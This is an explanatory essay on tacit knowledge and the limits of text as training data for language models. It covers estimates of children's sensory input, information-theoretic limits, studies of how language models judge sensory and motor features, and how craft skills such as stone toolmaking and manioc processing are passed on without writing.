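Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who wants AI systems to learn from video, thinks the help comes from seeing. He compares the data that reaches a child's eyes by the age of four with the text used to train a language model. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, wrote down an early version of the sum. The child has been awake for 16,000 hours, and each eye has a million optic nerve fibres that carry 10 bytes a second:

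16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The text comes to 10¹³ tokens at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. In the notes, Le gets half this total by also multiplying by the number of words per token, which doesn't belong in the calculation. The child's total is nearly 60 times as large as the text's, though LeCun gave the factor as 50.

The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a version in which the child and the text each come to about 10¹⁴ bytes. The text figure has risen about fivefold, while the child's has fallen about tenfold. The formula gives this lower figure for the child if each fibre carries 1 byte a second instead of 10.

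The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister provide a way to check LeCun's two rates. A nerve cell conveys about 2 bits each time it fires, and strong stimuli can make the fibres of the optic nerve fire about 50 times a second on average. That is 100 bits, or 12.5 bytes, a second per fibre. LeCun's earlier rate is therefore close to the maximum, while his later one corresponds to four firings a second. Neither rate is a measurement of what a real child receives over four years.

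A bigger problem for the comparison is that blind children grow up to reason and talk like anyone else without any of these bytes. LeCun answers, in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, that they have touch. A reply under *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites blind and deafblind people as evidence against explaining human intelligence by the abundance of sensory data, except where the missing sense is directly relevant to the task. It also argues that the comparison should include models' own visual training data. That could matter a great deal, because a million hours of video is more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. Some of that video, however, may enter training only as transcripts.

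### Ten bits a second

The child's lead disappears if we count the information people use instead of the information that reaches them. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected nearly a century of measurements and concluded that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second.

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about 1 bit on average, so the typist's output is about 10 bits a second. Perception seems to be no faster. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before starting. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the champion took in about 65 bits, or 12 a second. Other results range from 5 bits a second for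 memorising binary digits to 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is a rough figure.

At that rate, the four-year-old's total is:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 bits ≈ 5.8 × 10⁸ bits ≈ 72 million bytes

A rate of 10 bits a second is 1.6 million times smaller than LeCun's later figure for the child, and 16 million times smaller than his earlier one. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

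| What is counted | Rate, both eyes or whole person | Total by age four, in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Signals from the eyes' colour receptors | 3.2 billion bits a second | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Signals in the optic nerves, LeCun's earlier rate | 160 million bits a second | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Signals in the optic nerves, rate implied by his later total | 16 million bits a second | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Information used in behaviour | 10 bits a second | 7.2 × 10⁷ |

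The child's total in the last row leaves out predictable detail, so a fair comparison should also leave it out of the model's 10¹⁴ bytes of text. Counting each character as 1 bit instead of a whole byte shrinks the corpus to about 1.3 × 10¹³ bytes, which is still about 170,000 times the child's total.

### What the numbers leave out

The figure of 10 bits depends on deciding in advance which differences matter. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a different key changes the text and counts as information, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. Zheng and Meister treat the force and exact timing of keystrokes as noise, which is reasonable for typing but would leave out much of a pianist's skill.

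One could define the pianist's task so that they count. This might not raise the total much, because people managed only 10 to 12 bits a second in laboratory tests of precise movement. But Zheng and Meister leave out activities such as dancing, where a correct performance is hard to define. It is also hard to define for a lot of craft skills.

People may also learn from sights they never act on or remember. Zheng and Meister argue that this learning may amount to little information, citing an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. Kittens normally see edges at every angle across 180 degrees, but these saw only a 40-degree range, and their brains partly adapted to it. Learning the new range perfectly would take log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Almost everything the brain learns from years of visual experience might therefore fit in a few numbers.

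I would not rely too heavily on the evidence from kittens, because the range of angles is about the simplest fact to learn from a scene.

A child learns how cloth folds and how a full cup differs from an empty one, and nobody has worked out how many bits that takes.

Counting bits of behaviour can also make knowledge look far too small. A surgeon's decision whether to operate carries at most 1 bit, but learning to make it correctly may have taken 20 years of practice. Counting bits of signal can make knowledge look too large. A television showing random static sends more unpredictable detail than one showing a baker at work, but a viewer can learn nothing from the static.

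LeCun's figures don't contradict Zheng and Meister's, because his describe what arrives at the eyes and theirs describe what comes out in behaviour. Neither set measures how many distinct skills people have that a corpus lacks. Billions of people can tie a knot, and they produce an enormous quantity of signals doing it, but a machine has to learn each knot only once. For the same reason, these totals can't confirm or refute Quintin Pope's assumption about how much of each generation's learning survives.

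### Writing that models can't reach

Some of what corpora lack is already written down. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, and that messaging apps hold about the same amount. Each estimate is roughly twice their median estimate for the indexed web.

The messaging estimate starts from the 100 billion messages a day that Meta's apps handled in 2020. With an average of 5.66 words per message, Villalobos and colleagues get 165 trillion tokens a year. They seem to have converted words to tokens the wrong way round, since their own ratio gives nearly 260 trillion. Email could add about 625 trillion tokens a year, assuming a tenth of all emails are unique and these average 50 words.

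They doubt that developers will use much of this text. Training on private messages would violate their writers' privacy, competing companies control the platforms, and social media posts are probably worse training material than web pages. Even if developers could use all the platforms and messages, they would run out of text only about a year and a half later, because corpora have been growing so fast.

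A token count may understate the value of private writing, though. When an engineer messages a colleague to ask why a pump keeps tripping, the answer may not be in any manual. Company files also contain a lot of this material, but Villalobos and colleagues' totals don't cover those files or archives that exist only on paper. Mancini's search is a reason not to estimate the missing amount with a familiar percentage.

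Coverage is also uneven across languages. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, the public collection of web pages behind many corpora, are in English. Villalobos and colleagues cite other estimates of English's share of the web, ranging from 20% to nearly 59%. If the 20% figure is right and Common Crawl under-samples other languages, the web is about 2.25 times as large as they thought, which hardly affects their forecast.

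The world has roughly 7,000 languages, and most have very little writing online. A community that farms, builds and treats illness in one of them may have a great deal of knowledge that is easy to put into words and that its members discuss every day. Some of it reaches text corpora when a botanist or anthropologist publishes in English, but then an outsider has chosen what to include.

### Measuring the loss instead

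A more useful measure would start from what a learner can do. Researchers could choose a task with a clear result, such as the share of loaves that pass inspection, and compare learners who have no instruction, learners who have only the relevant text, and learners who also get demonstrations and supervised practice. The share of the improvement that text fails to deliver is then:

missing share = (*F* − *T*) / (*F* − *N*)

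Here *F* is the score with full training, *T* the score with text alone and *N* the score with no instruction. If untrained bakers pass 20% of the time, readers 50% and apprentices 90%, the missing share is 40/70, or about 57%.

The experiment with math tutors comes close to this design, but uses experts' replies instead of full training. The framework from the experts' interviews closed about half the gap in scores between novices and experts, and the best guide GPT-4o wrote closed all of it. Because the result depended heavily on which text the novices had, researchers running such a study should state whether they are testing what people have already written or the best account anyone could write.

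The size of the unwritten part also depends on the learner. An adult reading a bread recipe has decades of experience handling wet and sticky things, which a robot lacks. AI developers could measure what recordings add by training one model on text alone and another on the same text plus recordings, then testing both on the same tasks. This would not show what practice would add beyond that.

Averaging the results over many tasks would give a percentage like the one consultants quote, but someone would first have to decide how much each task should count. That choice could change the missing share considerably. Weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them would emphasize cooking and cleaning, while weighting them by their value to scientific research would emphasize laboratory technique.

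## What can a model work out from text that was never stated?

Readers often infer things that a writer never stated. Someone's letters may reveal where they grew up, how much schooling they had and whether they liked the person they were writing to. Language models can pick up unstated knowledge in a similar way, because people's skills and habits affect what they write.

Pretraining penalises a model for each token by −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that on a computer repair forum, anyone who asks for help without naming their operating system gets the reply "Which system?" Nobody has ever posted this custom as a rule, so a model has to learn it from exchanges like these. Doing so lowers its penalty. A model that hasn't learned the custom might give the reply a probability of 1 in 64, for a total penalty of 6 bits, while one that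 has might give it a probability of 1 in 4, for a total of 2 bits.

Models learn grammar and the house style of a newspaper in the same way. According to Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), there is fairly robust evidence that they represent grammatical rules internally. Traces of unstated knowledge in text may also help explain why models have outscored expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments, since practitioners seldom publish that kind of knowledge.

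Prediction rewards anything that works, though, including shortcuts. Budding describes an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses but had learned to look for a watermark that appeared on every horse picture in its training set. A language model could likewise learn which phrases experts use without learning what the experts know. A skill also leaves no trace in text unless it affects what people write. If every baker writes "knead until ready", whatever "ready" feels like to them, a model can't learn that feeling from the phrase.

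### An exact limit

Information theory makes this last point precise. Let *S* be a skill, *T* the whole corpus and *M* the trained model. The mutual information *I*(*S*;*T*) is the average number of bits by which reading *T* reduces uncertainty about *S*. If the model learns about *S* only through *T*, the data processing inequality holds:

*I*(*S*;*M*) ≤ *I*(*S*;*T*)

The text *T* and the model *M* together carry *I*(*S*;*T*) + *I*(*S*;*M*|*T*) bits about the skill *S*. The second term is zero, because the model adds nothing about the skill once the text is known. The same total equals *I*(*S*;*M*) + *I*(*S*;*T*|*M*). Its second term cannot be negative, so *I*(*S*;*M*) cannot be larger than *I*(*S*;*T*).

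Suppose a baker uses either more water or less and kneads for either a long or a short time, with all four combinations equally likely. Identifying the baker's method takes 2 bits. The recipe gives the amount of water but only says to knead until ready, so it supplies 1 bit. A model trained on the recipe alone, however large, can't predict the whole method correctly more than half the time.

A letter from the baker's apprentice can supply the missing bit if apprentices always complain of sore arms when the kneading is long and never when it is short. A model that learns from both texts can then work out how long the baker kneads, even though nobody has written it down. Real clues are less reliable. If apprentices mention sore arms in 90% of letters written after long kneading and 10% of those written after short kneading, one letter carries 1 − *H*(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits, where *H*(0.1) is the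 uncertainty about an event with a 10% probability. Two letters with independent errors carry about 0.74 bits together. A large corpus may contain thousands of weak clues like these to the same unstated fact.

The inequality limits what a model can learn about how the baker works, but not how good the model's bread recipe can be. A model may be able to reach the same competence another way. Polanyi's rule for cyclists, for example, follows from ordinary mechanics. A model that has learned enough written physics and control theory could derive a controller that keeps a motorised bicycle upright, without learning anything about how people do it. It would still need measurements of the particular bicycle, such as its weight and how quickly the steering responds.

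The inequality also does not account for the work of drawing conclusions. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but Ryle's bad chess player could know all the rules and still not find that move.

Successes in the experiments below are more informative than failures. If a model trained only on text gets something right about the senses, the text must have contained at least that much information. If the model fails, either the text lacked the information or the model didn't extract it.

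### Colour without sight

Language can convey a lot about an experience someone has never had. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many people blind from birth know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, and that they can make causal inferences about colour.

Marina Bedny's research group at Johns Hopkins University found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to name yellow as the colour of a banana or red as the colour of a stop sign. But the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match in colour than two cars. Talk seems to convey the reasons behind objects' colours better than it conveys the colour of each object.

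Knowledge of animals' appearance has similar gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study it describes, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups.

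Even some odd color associations can exist without sight. Sighted people tend to think of red as heavier than yellow. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari and colleagues (2018) found a weaker form of the same tendency in people who became blind early in life.

Unlike a text-only model, blind people can ask questions and hear tone of voice, and they know from touch and hearing what it is like to perceive something. A model has far more words to learn from, but it's unclear how much this makes up for what it lacks.

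### Predicting what people sense

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, ran a similar test on models. They gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 written specifications of two stimuli, such as web colour codes, and asked how similar the two would seem on a scale from 0 to 1. Each prompt included three examples of human ratings. They averaged ten answers for each pair and correlated the averages with data from people who had seen, heard or tasted the stimuli themselves. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation.

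| Sense | Stimuli | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones across two octaves | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The scores for pitch and consonants are about as high as agreement among people allows. When the researchers split the human raters into halves, the ratings from each half correlated at 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants. These two sets of human data were also new, so the models could not have memorised them.

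Western listeners hear two tones an octave apart as unusually similar, and the models' similarity ratings also peaked at that interval. In a separate test of colour names, GPT-4 divided up blues and purples differently in Russian and in English, much as speakers of the two languages do. However, it overused turquoise, which was its most common choice for 46 of 330 colour samples, while people most often chose it for only 15.

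Marjieh and colleagues call their results a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains, which fits the inequality. But part of the success with pitch may come from applying rules stated in text. Someone who has read that doubling a frequency raises a tone by an octave can apply this to a pair of numbers without ever having heard a note. GPT-4 mentioned octaves and frequency ratios when the researchers asked it to explain its ratings. Timbre, which is harder to derive from a formula, had the lowest score.

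In a follow-up, *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) studied smaller open models, where researchers can measure how close together the internal representations of two colours or tastes are. Colours formed a rough circle and tones an arc. The pattern was usually weak in the early layers, clearest in the middle and weaker again toward the output. Singh and Chopra don't explain how these shapes arise, but they cite a theory that traces such geometry to patterns in how words occur together. For example, writers mention orange in many of the same contexts as red and yellow, which could place it between them even if nobody states the order. They also warn that an arrangement similar to that of human perception is not evidence that a model perceives as humans do.

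### From emotion to movement

People learn much more from their senses than how similar colours are. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested about 4,442 words on 18 features. Seven were non-sensorimotor, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six were sensory, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five were about movement, such as how much they experience it by moving their torso. The human ratings came from two existing collections with more than 4,000 raters in total.

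The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. On the questions about senses and movement, the ChatGPT models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers instead asked how much "human beings" experience each word.

The models matched people most closely on the non-sensorimotor features. GPT-4's ratings of pleasantness correlated at 0.93 with the human average, compared with 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions. Xu and colleagues also checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no evidence that GPT-4 fell short on any of the seven non-sensorimotor features, on four of the six sensory features, or on two of the five movement features. The other three models fell short on every sensory and movement feature.

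When the researchers compared how whole sets of ratings arranged the words, the ChatGPT models did only slightly worse on the senses than on non-sensorimotor features, but much worse on movement. The Google models did about equally poorly on the senses and movement. The steady decline from emotion to senses to movement is therefore clearer in the ChatGPT models.

Xu and colleagues suggest either that people describe movements less often than sights and sounds, or that understanding movements depends more on having a body. The inequality applies to the first explanation, since a model can't learn about movements from text that contains no trace of them. The second would be a problem even if people often wrote about movement.

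To estimate the effect of images, one study compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM. In each pair, only the newer model had trained on images as well as text. The newer models improved most on features closely tied to vision, such as how easy a word is to picture. The strength of a feature's link to vision explained 70% of the variation in improvement for the ChatGPT models, but only 26% for Google's. The newer models also improved on touch, perhaps because people can see that a thing is rough or soft.

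Marjieh and colleagues instead attributed GPT-4's improvement to richer training on text, since its lead over the average of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 was about as large on pitch, taste and consonants as on colour. Neither comparison isolates the effect of training on images, because the newer models differ from the older ones in many other ways.

Training on recordings doesn't guarantee a close match to human judgments either. *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026) tested for sound symbolism, the tendency of people to hear some words as rounded and others as pointed, in eight models that take in real audio. The best model had a correlation of only 0.47 with human ratings, where the highest possible was about 0.84, and three showed no significant correlation.

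### Newer models

The models in the study by Xu and colleagues date from 2023. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 newer and mostly stronger models on a different set of ratings, which covers 751 nouns and 14 features. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, and the highest correlation possible with this data is about 0.87. Leading models now do very well on the senses but are still weak on movement, which this set covers with a single question about self-motion.

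| Model | Senses | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | –0.16 | 0.53 |

Given the last two rows, the low scores on movement are hard to attribute to the corpora. Llama 3.1 8B, a small text-only model, gave movement ratings closer to people's than any of the three leading models did. Text must therefore contain at least enough information about which words people connect with movement to produce Llama's ratings. The leading models may have understood the question differently from the human raters.

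Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, give another reason to think that models contain more knowledge than these tests reveal. They briefly trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of 2,358 English words. On an evaluation set of 1,572 words, the correlation between the model's arrangement of the words and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Part of that gain comes from new information about the senses in the ratings. But training only on Dutch ratings of the senses also raised the match for movement in English, from 0.11 to 0.35, presumably by drawing on connections the model had already learned.

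The improvement depended on the form of the training. Fine-tuning on sensory questions and answers instead of ratings raised the match for movement to only 0.14.

Models' answers are much less human-like when a question is open-ended than when it asks about something specific. Chlapanis and colleagues also asked for four things that come to mind for abstract words such as "justice". People mentioned feelings and inner states more often than the models did, while the models relied more on associated words. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, out of a possible 0.97, and larger models did no better. Blind people who can name a fruit's colour but don't sort by it show a similar gap between knowing a fact and using it.

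All these tests measure knowledge about experience, which is very different from bodily skill. A model could perfectly match people's judgments of how much "kick" involves the foot and still be unable to control a leg.

### The reasoning behind finished text

Writers leave out most of the thinking that led to their conclusions. A published proof rarely includes the failed attempts, and a textbook may skip steps that its author finds obvious. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat finished text as a compressed result of this thinking and try to reconstruct what is missing.

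Researchers split mathematical web pages into passages of about eight sentences. For each passage, GPT-4o-mini wrote the background knowledge and reasoning that could have led to it. One page, for instance, included an instruction to shift data so that the average is zero before a statistical analysis. GPT-4o-mini added an explanation of how skipping this step would make the results misleading. They then trained TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion weights, on the passages together with the inferred background and reasoning.

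After repeated training on 480 million tokens of web pages alone, TinyLlama solved 5.7% of MATH, a set of competition problems. With the inferred thoughts added, it solved 25.4%. The thoughts helped more than extra pages or rewritten ones. A model trained on 8 billion tokens of fresh text solved 11.2%, and one trained on pages that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to include detailed reasoning solved 19.4%.

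GPT-4o-mini had learned mathematics from a much larger corpus, so some of the gain probably came from knowledge that was not in the pages. A second experiment mostly avoids this problem. After a short start on thoughts from GPT-4o-mini, the small model wrote its own. For each passage *X* it produced four candidate thoughts *Z* and chose among them at random, with chances proportional to these weights:

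*w* = *p*(*Z*,*X*) / *q*(*Z*|*X*)

Here *p*(*Z*,*X*) is the probability the model assigns to the thought followed by the passage, and *q*(*Z*|*X*) is the probability of generating that thought given the passage. The weight favours thoughts that are plausible in themselves and make the passage easier to predict. The researchers trained a new copy of the model on the chosen thoughts, used it to generate better ones, and repeated the process. MATH scores rose for three rounds and exceeded those of models given the same amount of training on the original pages.

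The model's own thoughts help it learn more of what the pages already contained but add no outside information, so the improvement doesn't violate the data processing inequality. It is uncertain how far this extends, because Ruan and colleagues used a small model and mostly mathematical text. Scores on simpler word problems fell over successive rounds when the model was given only a few examples, but not after it was trained on such problems.

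The inferred thoughts are also only plausible guesses at what the authors were thinking. This hardly matters in mathematics, where any valid way to reach the answer will do. It matters more for a surgeon's decision to operate, because a plausible reconstruction could miss the one observation that decided it. The same risk applies when models put experts' decisions into words, as GPT-4o did with the math tutors.

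### Tacit knowledge inside a model

Budding argues that language models can themselves have tacit knowledge, in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies set out in 1990.

Davies was looking for something between two simpler ideas. An expert system has explicit knowledge of its rules, because it looks them up in a store. At the other extreme, any system conforms to a rule if its answers happen to fit, even if it has memorised every answer separately. For Davies, a system knows a rule tacitly if a single mechanism inside it produces all the answers that the rule covers. He set three conditions:

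- the system's inputs and outputs have meanings;
- one internal mechanism handles all the inputs that share a pattern, such as every question about where the Eiffel Tower is;
- those inputs have some property in common that brings the mechanism into play.

Davies thought neural networks would fail the third condition. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases need not share any identical property. Budding replies that it's enough for a model to represent similar inputs in similar ways, which language models do. This weakens the condition, because similar representations could still lead to different mechanisms, so her case depends heavily on evidence that the mechanism is shared.

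In experiments on GPT-J, an early language model, Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a small part of the network to change a single fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The model then gave the new answer to differently worded questions, while most unrelated answers stayed the same. If GPT-J had memorised each sentence separately, changing one should not have affected the others.

But the edits did not always carry over, and they sometimes affected unrelated facts. Other researchers found that editing different parts of the network worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model stores a fact. Budding calls the evidence preliminary for these reasons.

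Even if she is right, this is not tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, which is what people can do but cannot fully explain. Davies's definition concerns how a system produces its answers, whether or not the system can also state the rule. GPT-J can say that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so Polanyi would not call this knowledge tacit. He would call a baker's feel for dough tacit because the baker cannot explain it, but it may not meet Davies's definition, since nobody knows whether a single mechanism in the baker's brain is responsible.

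## How is craft skill passed on without writing?

People made stone tools for more than two million years before anyone could write, and many crafts are still taught person to person with little help from text. In an apprenticeship, a learner works beside a skilled person for months or years. The master demonstrates a task, the apprentice tries to copy it, and the master corrects the attempt. The tasks get harder as the apprentice improves. A bakery might start someone on weighing flour, then move them to shaping rolls, and let them judge the dough only once they are unlikely to spoil a batch.

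A book can't easily correct a reader's mistakes because it gives everyone the same advice. A master can see whether a particular apprentice is pressing too hard or stopping too soon. Formal teaching isn't universal, though. *Children and innovation* cites an observer of the Netsilik, an Inuit people of Arctic Canada, who reported that they learned entirely by watching and imitating. Children in the region had toys to practise with, and many years to do it.

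### Learning to make stone tools

Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015) tested what teaching adds by having 184 University of St Andrews students learn to make the oldest well-known kind of stone tool (*Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*). The toolmaker hits a lump of flint, called the core, with a hammerstone to knock off sharp flakes. Success depends on striking near the core's edge, at a point where the angle is right.

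Students learned in chains of up to five or ten people, and a trained experimenter taught the first person in each chain. Each student had five minutes to learn and up to 20 minutes to make as many good flakes as possible from one core, then became the tutor for the next student. Everyone had a core and a hammerstone to practise with, but they received different kinds of help. The table gives estimates for the first student in a chain. The quality score combines each flake's mass, diameter and length of cutting edge.

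| What the pupil got from the tutor | Total flake quality | Share of flakes that were usable | Usable flakes per 100 strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished flakes only | 13.0 | 55% | 3 |
| A view of the tutor at work | 15.7 | 58% | 4 |
| The same, but the tutor could slow down and adjust the pupil's grip | 15.4 | 72% | 6 |
| All of this, plus gestures | 19.8 | 72% | 7 |
| All of this, plus speech | 23.6 | 73% | 10 |

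Watching the tutor was hardly better than looking at finished flakes. Morgan and colleagues suggest that the strike is too fast for a beginner to see exactly where the stone lands and at what angle. Tutors who could adjust a pupil's grip and slow down raised the share of usable flakes without speaking, and speech added almost nothing to that share. Speech helped most with the number of usable flakes per strike. Pupils who learn a phrase such as "platform angle" know what to look at, and they can use the phrase later when they become tutors.

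The experiment was small, with only six chains for each of the five methods. On total quality, speech was clearly better than watching or silent help, but its advantage over gestures was less certain. The benefits of teaching faded quickly, and by the fifth person in a chain, students performed about equally well whichever method they had used. Tutors soon stopped giving correct advice about the angle, although advice about striking near the edge survived longer. Morgan and colleagues attribute this decline to the lessons lasting only five minutes, since toolmaking apprenticeships last several years and precise control of how the stone breaks can take decades to learn.

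The students who heard speech also watched a demonstration, saw gestures and handled a stone, so the experiment can't show how well a written manual would work.

Some crafts need less teaching. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* concludes from a basket-making experiment that teaching was useful but not essential. A finished basket shows much of how it was made, whereas a stone flake shows little about the strike that produced it.

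### Steps that nobody can explain

A learner can also follow a practice without knowing why it works. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich calls such practices causally opaque, because people can't easily work out what each step does or how much it matters. His best-known example is the preparation of bitter manioc, or cassava, a root that contains cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon spend about a quarter of their day making it safe to eat.

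Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, explain the procedure using measurements by Darna Dufour, who found that every stage reduces the cyanide. The stages up to and including boiling remove most of the poison. They also remove the bitter taste and the risk of immediate illness, so their value is obvious. The women then leave the manioc for a few days, which removes most of the remaining cyanide.

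In a passage reprinted by New Liturgical Movement (2021), Henrich imagines a mother who finds a quicker way to process a bitter food. The shorter method removes the bitterness and leaves her more time for her children, but years later her family develops chronic cyanide poisoning. Tasting the food more carefully would not have helped because, according to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, amounts of cyanide too small to taste can cause serious harm over time. Although her experiment was sensible, it misled her, and her family would have been safer if she had blindly copied the longer method.

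Henrich concludes that evolution has made people inclined to trust tradition over their own judgement. Mercier and Morin offer a simpler explanation for the last step. Dufour told them that the delay gives manioc bread a sourdough taste and a more bread-like texture, which the Tukanoans prefer. Waiting also takes little effort. Mercier and Morin admit that people may like the taste only because they grew up with it, and suggest offering both kinds of bread to people from other cultures. On either explanation, people can keep following the step for generations without knowing about the cyanide.

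A comment on their essay quotes the physician Hans Rosling on an outbreak of paralysis in 1981. Everyone in the district knew that cassava needed three days of processing and did it, so nobody had ever heard of a poisoning. After a terrible harvest, farmers sold all their processed cassava and ate roots straight from the fields. Mercier replied that these were probably acute symptoms, which are much easier to connect with food than slow poisoning is.

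Unlike the baker's touch, a causally opaque step such as "leave it for a few days" is easy to write down, but a writer who doesn't know that it matters may leave it out. Someone summarising the Tukanoan method might reasonably write "boil until no longer bitter", which would be a dangerous recipe. A learner who copies everything the women do avoids this mistake, but also copies any steps that do nothing.

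Copying is less reliable when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people adapting a technique to new materials or a new environment often need to know why it worked. For example, a cook has to know about the cyanide to test whether a new method removes it, and without that test can't safely change the steps.

### Better wheels without better understanding

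In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether a technology can improve without its users understanding it any better. They gave French university students a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel roll down a one-metre track as quickly as possible. The students worked in 14 chains of five, and each student after the first saw the previous student's last two arrangements of the weights and how fast the wheel had rolled with each.

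Two things determine the wheel's speed. The wheel is easier to spin when the weights are close to the axle, and placing them unevenly can help it start faster. After their attempts, students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be quicker.

The average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students in the chains to 145.7 for the fifth, more than two-thirds of the possible improvement. The time for a run fell from about 29 seconds to 25. The average score on the prediction test essentially didn't change, going from 4.60 to 4.47.

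In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. Their wheels improved about as much as those in the other chains. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one covering both factors, and 18 received an irrelevant one. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse. They also tried a narrower range of wheels, which probably explains why they missed the other factor. A craftsperson's written explanation could mislead readers in the same way, even if the craftsperson's methods are excellent.

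Olivier Morin said in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that imperfect understanding is still understanding. The students did not move the weights at random, and mostly avoided arrangements that would slow the wheel down. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* cites another study with the same design in which understanding did help. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* objects that literate students with some knowledge of physics, working in a controlled setting, poorly represent people who gather materials, make their own bows and hunt with them. The experiment shows that a technology can improve without better understanding, but it does not show how often crafts have developed that way.

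It also shows that a causally opaque technology can be easy to record. Each weight had 12 possible positions, so four numbers and a time were all a student needed to inherit. A computer could have used the same records to improve the wheel. Equivalent records for a craft would have to include materials and movements as well as results, and craftspeople seldom keep such records.

### The lost kayaks

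A community can lose an unrecorded skill when the people who have it die. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes how this may have happened to the Polar Inuit (Inughuit) of northwest Greenland. Explorers who wintered with them in 1853 and 1861 reported that they had no kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). They could not hunt caribou, and they caught few of the fish that were plentiful in nearby streams.

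Boyd and colleagues attribute the loss of kayak and bow making to an epidemic in the 1820s that killed the older, more knowledgeable people. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions, so they lost the finished tools they might have copied as well as their teachers. They remembered that kayaks and bows existed but could not make them.

In about 1862, a group of Inuit from Baffin Island reached the Polar Inuit after a journey of many years. One of them was Merqusâq, then barely an adolescent, whom the explorer Knud Rasmussen interviewed four decades later. According to *Merqusâq (Ca. 1850-1916)*, the migrants reintroduced the kayak and the bow. The Polar Inuit adopted both immediately, and their population began to grow. Their kayaks around 1900 resembled the wide ones of Baffin Island more than the narrow ones of West Greenland, which suggests that they learned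 the design from the migrants rather than reconstructing it from memory.

The date and cause are less certain than this account suggests. LeMoine and Darwent (2016), in *Development of Polar Inughuit Culture in the Smith Sound Region*, place the loss before the first European contact in 1818, which would rule out an epidemic in the 1820s. LeMoine, Kaplan and Darwent (2016), in *Living on the Edge*, still consider an epidemic the likely cause, but say only that the loss happened some generations before the migrants came. Walls, Knudsen and Larsen (2015), in *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century*, dated antler from an old kayak and argued that people in the area had used kayaks until shortly before the colonial period.

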